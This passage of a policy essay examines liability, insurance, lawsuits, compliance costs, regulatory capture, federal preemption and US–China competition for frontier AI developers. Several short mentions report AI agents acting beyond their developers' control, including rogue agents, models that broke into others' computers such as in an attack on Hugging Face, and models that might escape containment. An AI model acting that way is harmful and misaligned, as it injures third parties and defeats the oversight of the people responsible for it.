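| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the harm | Nobody has settled what reasonable care is, and most of the evidence is inside the company |
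| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm, however careful it was | Courts traditionally keep this rule for a few activities, such as blasting |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The court must accept that the model is a product and that its design or warnings were defective |

Under a well-known test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test for a few more weeks, the delay costs $0.375 billion and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so skipping the tests would be negligent.

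The victims could still lose, because civil courts usually require them to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. These tests would have halved the chance of disaster, so there is only a 50% chance that they would have prevented the one that happened, and the victims need more than 50%. A developer could skip many useful precautions and never pay damages, unless courts relax the rule, as some do for patients whose doctors missed a treatable cancer.

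Under strict liability, victims don't have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. The developer must also pay for harm that occurs even when it has taken every reasonable precaution.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, have brought product liability claims against OpenAI. They accuse the company of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. In California, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants who cannot see the company's files.

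When a criminal uses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often reject this argument if the crime was foreseeable. A developer whose own safety framework discusses biological weapons would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The victims would still have to find out which model the attacker used. Rogue agents are easier to trace, and since January 2026 California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

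### Full payment can deter too much

If the developer in the original release example had to pay for the whole $200 billion disaster, its expected cost would be $2 billion, four times what it would earn. It would therefore hold the model back, as society would want.

If users gained $2 billion from the model instead of $1 billion, the total benefit would be $2.5 billion, so society should want the release. The developer would still refuse, because it would still earn $0.5 billion and expect to pay $2 billion. It would make the right choice if it had to pay $40 billion after a disaster, because it would then accept a risk of up to 1.25%, the same limit as society's. For the original model, the right figure was about $67 billion. But courts set damages by what victims lost and have no practical way to adjust them for what users gained.

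Higher prices would solve part of the problem. If every developer faced the same liability, all of them could charge more, and customers who gained a lot from a model would help pay for its risks. But a developer can't charge everyone who benefits, such as a patient whose doctor learns of a cure that a model helped to find.

Liability could realistically make developers too cautious about everyday harms, where a chatbot may help millions of people and injure a few who can easily identify it. For a biological attack, liability is more likely to deter developers too little, because the victims may never identify the model involved and their losses may exceed anything the developer could pay.

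### When the company cannot pay

In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its owners ignore any harm above that amount. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer earns $0.5 billion from a release and that its owners lose everything if damages exceed the company's value.

| Value of the company | Possible disaster | Society's expected loss | Owners' expected loss | Owners' choice |
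|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 billion, 1% chance | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | Release |
| $1.5 trillion | $200 billion, 1% chance | $2 billion | $2 billion | Hold back |
| $1.5 trillion | $20 trillion, 0.01% chance | $2 billion | $0.15 billion | Release |

The leading developers can pay for more of the harm they might cause than they could a few years ago, as Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its offer price shows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount that insurers could mostly cover. Anthropic could, since by Mowshowitz's count it had more than six times that much on hand in October. But in a very rare and very large disaster, such as a pandemic, the owners would still lose far less than everyone else, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

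A high share price also deters the owners more than it compensates the victims. After a $200 billion disaster, Anthropic's shares might be worth very little, and victims would have to compete for its cash with the companies it owes for computing.

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before a disaster. If the $20 billion company in the table had to insure against the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be at least $2 billion, so the company would hold the model back. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules modelled on nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for certain serious accidents, and victims could not sue anyone else, such as a chip supplier. Legislators would cap liability well above what a developer could pay by itself, and would require insurance. Victims might then receive more than they would from a bankrupt company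 with unlimited liability.

American reactor operators each carry $500 million of insurance per site. If an accident costs more, they must all contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Sharing the cost also gives each operator a reason to care whether the others are safe. That incentive would be useful among competing AI developers, but a pool of five would be small, and even $16 billion would cover only 8% of the disaster in the example.

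Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages after near misses to charge companies for the risk of disasters too large for them to pay for. Suppose the $20 billion company's release also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, which would do $100 million of damage and reveal the same fault that could cause the disaster. The disaster would leave $180 billion of damage unpaid, an expected cost of $1.8 billion. A court could recover this by adding $18 billion in punitive damages if the minor accident happened, because a 10% chance of paying $18 billion is also an expected cost of $1.8 billion.

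*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damage, and here they would be 180 times as large. Juries would also have to estimate how closely an accident resembled a catastrophe that had never happened, so developers would get a confusing signal about what to fix. An $18 billion penalty would give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, even though other developers need to hear about them.

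The same paper argues that it would be better for the government to insure the largest risks and charge each developer according to the danger it creates. For the company, this would work much like a tax on risk. A charge of $2 billion would stop the release in the example whether or not the company could survive a disaster. Because the company would pay in advance, the charge could even discourage it from risking extinction, although the government could not pay any claims afterwards. But officials would have to estimate the chance of disaster. If they put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, the charge would be $200 million and the developer would go ahead.

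### Insurers are backing away

Private insurers also find the risk hard to price. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies, warning that claims could reach billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In late 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and some other harms "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to other policies, including those that protect directors, as Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports.

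By July 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies (LaPorte, 2026, *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*). Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions in every policy, and large customers can negotiate. The law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that cyber and property policies may still cover some AI losses. Some British insurers now explicitly cover AI instead, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but he is probably right because so much ordinary software now contains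 AI.

Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, not the companies that build frontier models, but they can still affect developers. A business whose insurer won't cover AI has more reason to ask the developer to cover its losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some promises of this kind with no upper limit. Such promises put the cost on the company best able to prevent the harm, but they do nothing for people outside the contract. Anthropic has also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

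CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that when insurers stop covering AI, the public loses both compensation and an incentive for companies to operate safely. Insurers can offer lower premiums to companies with good safety practices, and those practices can then become standard across an industry. If a government made insurance compulsory now, nobody might be willing to sell it, so in practice the government would have to provide some of the cover itself.

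### Claims for harm already done

A lawsuit has led an AI developer to pay when the victims were easy to identify. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for using pirated books, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the full amount. Copyright law sets damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much each copy had cost them, which made their case easier than that of a person injured by a chatbot.

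In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a 14-year-old's death to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also named Google and the chatbot company's founders as defendants. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product.

More rulings should follow, because there are now many cases. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, mainly accusing it of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Private claimants filed five more suits that week, and California has combined many of the earlier ones into a single proceeding. Florida had already sued in June. EPIC's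 *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care and that selling ChatGPT there is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also names Altman personally. If he had to pay damages himself, the limit on what the company can pay would affect his decisions less.

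Legislators have proposed bills that would make such claims easier or harder. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their model to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and keep it up to date. Each bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

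The EU has gone further by revising its product liability rules to explicitly cover software, including AI. The revised rules apply to products put on sale after 9 December 2026. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use these rules after an attack on its computers.

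An exemption like the one in the RISE Act gives developers a clear reason to publish information, and doctors would know that they remain responsible for checking a model's advice. But publishing a model's weaknesses does not fix them. Similarly, under an exemption for following a safety standard, a developer that already qualifies gains no further protection by being safer.

American courts have usually treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care rather than as a complete defence. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing radio warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Frontier developers write many of their own standards, so courts should keep the power to find those standards inadequate. Legislators could offer something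 less than a complete defence, such as protection from punitive damages, to companies that follow a standard and pass an independent audit.

### Suing before the harm happens

To win a court order preventing a future disaster, a claimant must persuade a judge that the disaster is likely enough to justify acting now. For frontier AI, the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence of past events that a claimant needs to win compensation. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that preventive suits can succeed.

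Some governments are trying both approaches in the same case. The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. In September, Florida asked the court hearing its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI replied that safety policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". The objection is reasonable because an order against OpenAI alone would send its customers to rivals that might be no safer.

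On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in San Francisco. They want the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Private parties can use this law to get a court order or their money back, but not damages.

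They must also have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the judge may well let the nonprofits sue.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

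- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work;
- putting advanced models into use despite a risk of catastrophe;
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers;
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain.

The hacking claim has the firmest basis, because breaking into computers is already illegal and there are known victims. The complaint says OpenAI took days to discover the July attack on Hugging Face, and cites later incidents involving a university library and Georgia's vote-count data. The claim against building artificial general intelligence depends much more on persuading the court that the work is a public nuisance, because no comparable law forbids it.

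The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements make it hard for the companies to say they never saw the danger. But a guess about the future of AI as a whole is weak evidence of the risk from any one company's next model, and if courts treat candid warnings as admissions, executives will have a reason to stop giving them.

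California judges can decline to apply this statute when a case would require them to make complex economic policy, and an order to freeze an industry probably would. A narrower order, such as one that kept agents off the live internet during hacking tests, would be easier to justify and enforce. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

CBS News reported on a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company that slowed down in response to the nonprofits might therefore have to show that it decided to do so alone.

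## What safety rules cost, and whom they favour

Lawsuits, tests, reports and waiting periods all cost companies something, and critics often treat the total as a single burden. It is really four costs, which fall on different people:

- Paperwork and staff: a company pays people to test models, write documents and answer officials.
- Delay: the company sells a new model later than it could have.
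- Lost secrecy: rivals or thieves learn something from what the company discloses.
- Lost competition: some companies shrink or never start, so customers have less choice and may pay more.

Losing secrecy hurts the leading company most because it has the most to hide, and its smaller rivals may gain from what it reveals. When a rule reduces competition, customers and newcomers lose while the surviving companies benefit. A rule that puts little burden on the companies that must obey it can therefore still do considerable harm to everyone else.

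### What the published estimates count

The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. Estimates for similar rules are a better guide to what companies pay.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with an early draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

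| Computation used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it based its cost estimates on interviews and assumptions rather than company accounts. The final Act requires protecting model weights from theft, which could be expensive and isn't included in the estimates. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be less than 1% of the investment in the largest model.

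Critics of regulation think official estimates of its cost are usually too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed requiring from AI companies under President Biden. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade groups replied that this was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

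Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These are guesses, but even 1,140 hours of a lawyer's time would cost only about $115,000 at the hourly rate that California's economists used for a different set of rules. Rinehart argues more convincingly that officials seldom check their estimates. When Congress's auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018, they found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

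Rules that cover ordinary businesses cost much more in total. California's economists expected new state rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions to cost about $3.4 billion in the first year, because they could apply to more than 50,000 companies. That is a good reason not to impose frontier rules on every business that uses AI, but it has little bearing on a law for a handful of developers.

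None of these estimates includes delay, which can cost far more than paperwork. In the earlier hypothetical, a month of testing cost the developer $125 million, roughly 80 times The Future Society's highest figure. Delay also hurts newcomers more. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during a test, while a start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell and may run out of cash.

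Nobody has reliably estimated how much lost secrecy costs AI companies. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of the company's research speed, which suggests that it values its secrets highly. But the redactions don't show how much disclosure would cost, because a company has reason to redact whether it would lose $1 million or $1 billion.

### Why a fixed cost favours large companies

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, and each would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit.

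| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Result after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | $5 million | $5 million loss |
| $500 million | 2% | $50 million | $40 million profit |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | $500 million | $490 million profit |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | $6.8 billion | $6.79 billion profit |

The company in the last row is roughly the size of Anthropic at its latest quarterly rate. The rule would barely affect a company that large but could force the smallest one to close.

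Legislators have tried to prevent this by exempting small companies. SB 53's most significant duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. The law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations has a similar effect, because training at that scale is so expensive. The Future Society estimates that a developer in 2023 needed to invest about €2 billion to build a model at that threshold. Better chips have since lowered the cost of computation, but a company that earns $50 million a year would still need rich investors to reach it.

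According to Frazier, start-ups dispute that the revenue exemptions spare them. They have some grounds, because a large customer may ask a small supplier for the same safety documents that the law requires from a big one. A start-up that adapts a very large downloaded model may also need a lawyer to determine whether it has become a frontier developer, since SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as part of training. These costs are probably far below $10 million a year.

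### What the thresholds miss

A revenue threshold exempts companies that have plenty of money but few sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product on sale. A company like that would escape most of SB 53's duties even if it trained a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House, avoids this problem by basing coverage on how much a company invests in AI research and development, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

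A compute threshold misses capable models trained with less compute. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 rivalled the leading American models of a few months earlier. Judging by its reported size and training data, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability at much lower cost.

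Models with downloadable weights are harder to regulate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. An exemption for small companies leaves this risk unaddressed. Removing the exemption would reduce the risk somewhat, but it would also impose the fixed cost of compliance on the companies least able to afford it.

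A quick screening test would also help if the full set of duties applied only to models that failed it. For downloadable models, the duties could fall on the company that publishes the weights instead of the thousands of businesses that download them. That would spare most start-ups, though the duties would be hard to enforce against a publisher in another country.

### The charge of regulatory capture

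Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by a regulated firm to serve its own interest, often against smaller rivals. Trump's adviser David Sacks made this charge after Amodei published his plan for legislation on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The full argument has four premises:

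1. Safety rules have large fixed costs.
2. Smaller rivals would have to pay them.
3. Large developers would gain more from weaker competition than they would spend on compliance.
4. Large developers have shaped the rules for that reason, at the public's expense.

Sacks is right that the costs are largely fixed. Amodei's plan would also cost more than the paperwork covered by the published estimates, because it includes outside testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods.

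His claim about who would pay is weaker. Frazier reports that Amodei has offered SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of laws that protect small companies. The table applies three sets of thresholds to four kinds of company. The third set comes from Anthropic's June proposal, which counts research spending as well as revenue.

| Company | SB 53's heaviest duties | EU duties for systemic risk | Anthropic's June proposal |
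|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank that adapts a small model for its own staff | No | No | No |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 10^24 operations | No | No, unless the Commission designates the model | No |
| New developer with no revenue, $2 billion a year for research and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | No | Yes | Yes |

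None of these rules would normally apply to the bank or the start-up, which are the kinds of company Sacks says he is worried about. Anthropic's proposal would cover the well-funded newcomer, which is the most likely to become a serious rival. But the hypothetical $10 million would be only 0.5% of the newcomer's research budget, so it would hardly keep it out of the market.

Slowing everyone down could protect Anthropic more than fixed costs would. Karpf points out that Amodei asked for slower AI development when his own company was ahead. If every developer has to wait 90 days between models, the leader may well keep its lead. With a capability threshold, however, the leader has to stop first while its rivals catch up. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, which is an odd choice if Anthropic only wanted to protect its position. It would make more sense if Anthropic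 expected to meet the agency's safety requirements sooner than its rivals.

Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the signers of the November statement that called Anthropic unsafe accused it in that statement of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic's October draft bill fits this accusation better than its November plan fits Sacks's. The draft would have overridden stronger state laws and made it very hard for the government to stop a release, which would have benefited all large developers, including Anthropic.

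Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, and replied that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". Outsiders cannot verify his motive, or Sacks's. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the administration, and start-up investors often gain from lighter rules. A rule that suits Anthropic may still protect the public, so a bill is better judged by whom it covers, what it forbids and which existing laws it removes than by its supporters' motives.

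### Where the political money went

Most of the known large donations early in the 2026 election campaign went to groups that favoured lighter regulation. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one light national rule, with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the committee made him its first target. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections.

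On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Roll Call reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government. Meta spent about $26 million, much of it on subjects other than AI.

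If large developers generally saw strict rules as a way to crush small rivals, they should have given more money to the people asking for strict rules. This is evidence against capture as an explanation for the industry as a whole, but not for Anthropic, which did pay to support regulation. Brockman's position seems to have changed. In a November 2026 essay, he and Sam Altman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, about 15 months after the launch of a committee that was using his money to fight state safety laws. His next donations will be better evidence of what he wants than the essay is.

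### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

A federal law that preempts state laws can set a minimum standard (often called a floor), which lets states add stricter rules, or a maximum (a ceiling), which does not. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a minimum but would lose it under a maximum.

The Trump administration has mostly wanted a maximum. After Republicans in Congress tried in November 2025 to add preemption to a defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. The order does not itself override state laws, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*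 points out, but it puts pressure on the states in other ways:

- A Justice Department task force, which began on 9 January 2026, challenges state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists state laws that it considers onerous and makes those states ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.

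On 20 March, the White House (2026) set out the law it wanted from Congress. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but they could not regulate AI development. Congress would not create a new body to make rules for AI. The White House wants national security agencies to understand frontier models, but it does not ask Congress to replace the safety duties that developers would no longer owe to California and New York.

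The White House also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. Depending on the wording, this could prevent the victims of a cyberattack from suing the developer under state law. Those victims never chose to use the model, so the provision would make the externality worse.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's three-year override would have covered only state laws that specifically regulate what developers do before they release a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with frontier laws in California and New York and with an Illinois bill that the governor had not yet signed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a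 national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The draft does not fit the argument about start-ups very well, because it could have removed the laws aimed at a few giant companies while keeping state rules on commercial chatbots and AI companions, which affect many more small businesses.

Since then, Congress has moved towards a federal minimum standard. Hashim and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act originally set a single national standard, but that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version with a federal minimum. Amodei's November plan also favours a minimum, unlike Anthropic's October draft.

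The choice has become more urgent because California wants to go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released a report he had commissioned. It recommends independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency shutdown orders and a power to limit how far AI can improve itself. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January. Congress could block them by making federal rules a maximum that states cannot exceed.

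### One national rule or state experiments

Developers sell the same model in every state, so a strict law in California can affect what Texans can buy, even though they have no vote in California's elections. If 50 states wrote different rules, companies would spend money complying with all of them without necessarily making their models safer. A federal agency could hire specialists that most states could not afford and use classified information about foreign threats.

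The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that, historically, differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption by Congress. The industry must also form a national market, in which the savings from a single rule outweigh the benefits of local choice. Congress is most likely to act when companies fear a growing number of state laws more than they fear one federal law.

The market for frontier AI is national, but state laws on it do not yet conflict much. New York copied much of its law from California, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours of discovering it will meet both states' deadlines. The Future Society estimates that even a completely separate set of documents and tests for a very large model would cost about €1.4 million. The case against a patchwork of state laws will become stronger if states start demanding different safeguards or ordering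 shutdowns on different grounds.

Weinberg defends state laws in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, arguing that independent legislatures try ideas that a single regulator would never consider. Such experiments work less well for frontier AI than for most policies. Researchers can compare employment in two states with different minimum wages, but California and Texas have the same AI models, so there is no difference in model safety to measure. States can still learn from each other's drafting. For example, SB 53's definition of an incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and legislators in other states can now avoid that mistake.

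Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that no single law can permanently divide authority over AI between Washington and the states. One possible compromise is to follow the Clean Air Act, which generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but lets California seek permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy. Carmakers therefore face two standards at most. A similar AI law would allow some experiments without creating 50 different sets of rules.

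Whichever arrangement Congress chooses, removing the state laws before a federal replacement is in force would be risky. Companies would save relatively little, and for a time no American law would require them to report a dangerous incident.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

The December 2025 order says the United States is in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. Whether safety rules would give China the lead depends on how far ahead American companies are, how long the rules delay them, and what Chinese developers do in the meantime.

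In AISI's tests, leading open models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The gap varies by task. Kimi K3 was only about 100 days behind on one simulated network but failed all the harder ExploitBench tasks. American companies have unreleased models, so their true lead may be longer.

| Rule | Likely delay | Share of a four- to seven-month lead |
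|---|---|---|
| Reports, audits and protected whistleblowing | Little or none | Little or none |
| A government test like the one for GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 6% to 11% |
| One 60- to 90-day wait, if the new model doubles research speed | 30 to 45 days | 14% to 38% |
| Two such waits a year | 60 to 90 days a year | 28% to 75% a year |

Reporting duties and short tests would do little to help China catch up. Repeated waiting periods could help it a great deal if only American companies had to observe them. At two waits a year, the whole American lead could disappear in 16 months to three and a half years. A single American halt of a year or more would also be enough to erase it.

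These figures hold only if Chinese developers keep advancing at the same speed while the Americans wait. The Chinese developers might slow down too, because they would have less American research to learn from and fewer new American models whose answers they could use to train their own. But a Chinese developer that found a better method of its own could close the gap much faster than the table shows.

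Since 2023, China has also required many generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch publicly. The rules mostly concern political content and do much less to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control. They show that the Chinese government is willing to delay its own companies, but not necessarily over the risks that worry American safety researchers.

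Some safety rules would help the United States stay ahead. A spy who stole the weights of the best American model could erase its lead in a day, so a duty to protect the weights serves both safety and competition. Access to computing power may also matter more to the American lead than a few weeks of testing. Amodei wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports while it seeks an agreement with China on AI safety. Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, has opposed him on China all year, according to Parekh. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

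Being first also protects a country from only some dangers. A lead gives American companies time to fix their software before an enemy has an equally good hacking tool, but it does not protect against an American model that its own developer cannot control. Rushing makes such a model more likely.

China and the United States could avoid much of the problem if both slowed down. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not commit either country to slowing down, and neither could easily check what the other's laboratories were doing. Until such checks are possible, Congress could require waiting periods that a federal agency may shorten if Chinese models begin to catch up. Companies would then have a reason to exaggerate China's progress, so the agency would need to test the Chinese models itself.
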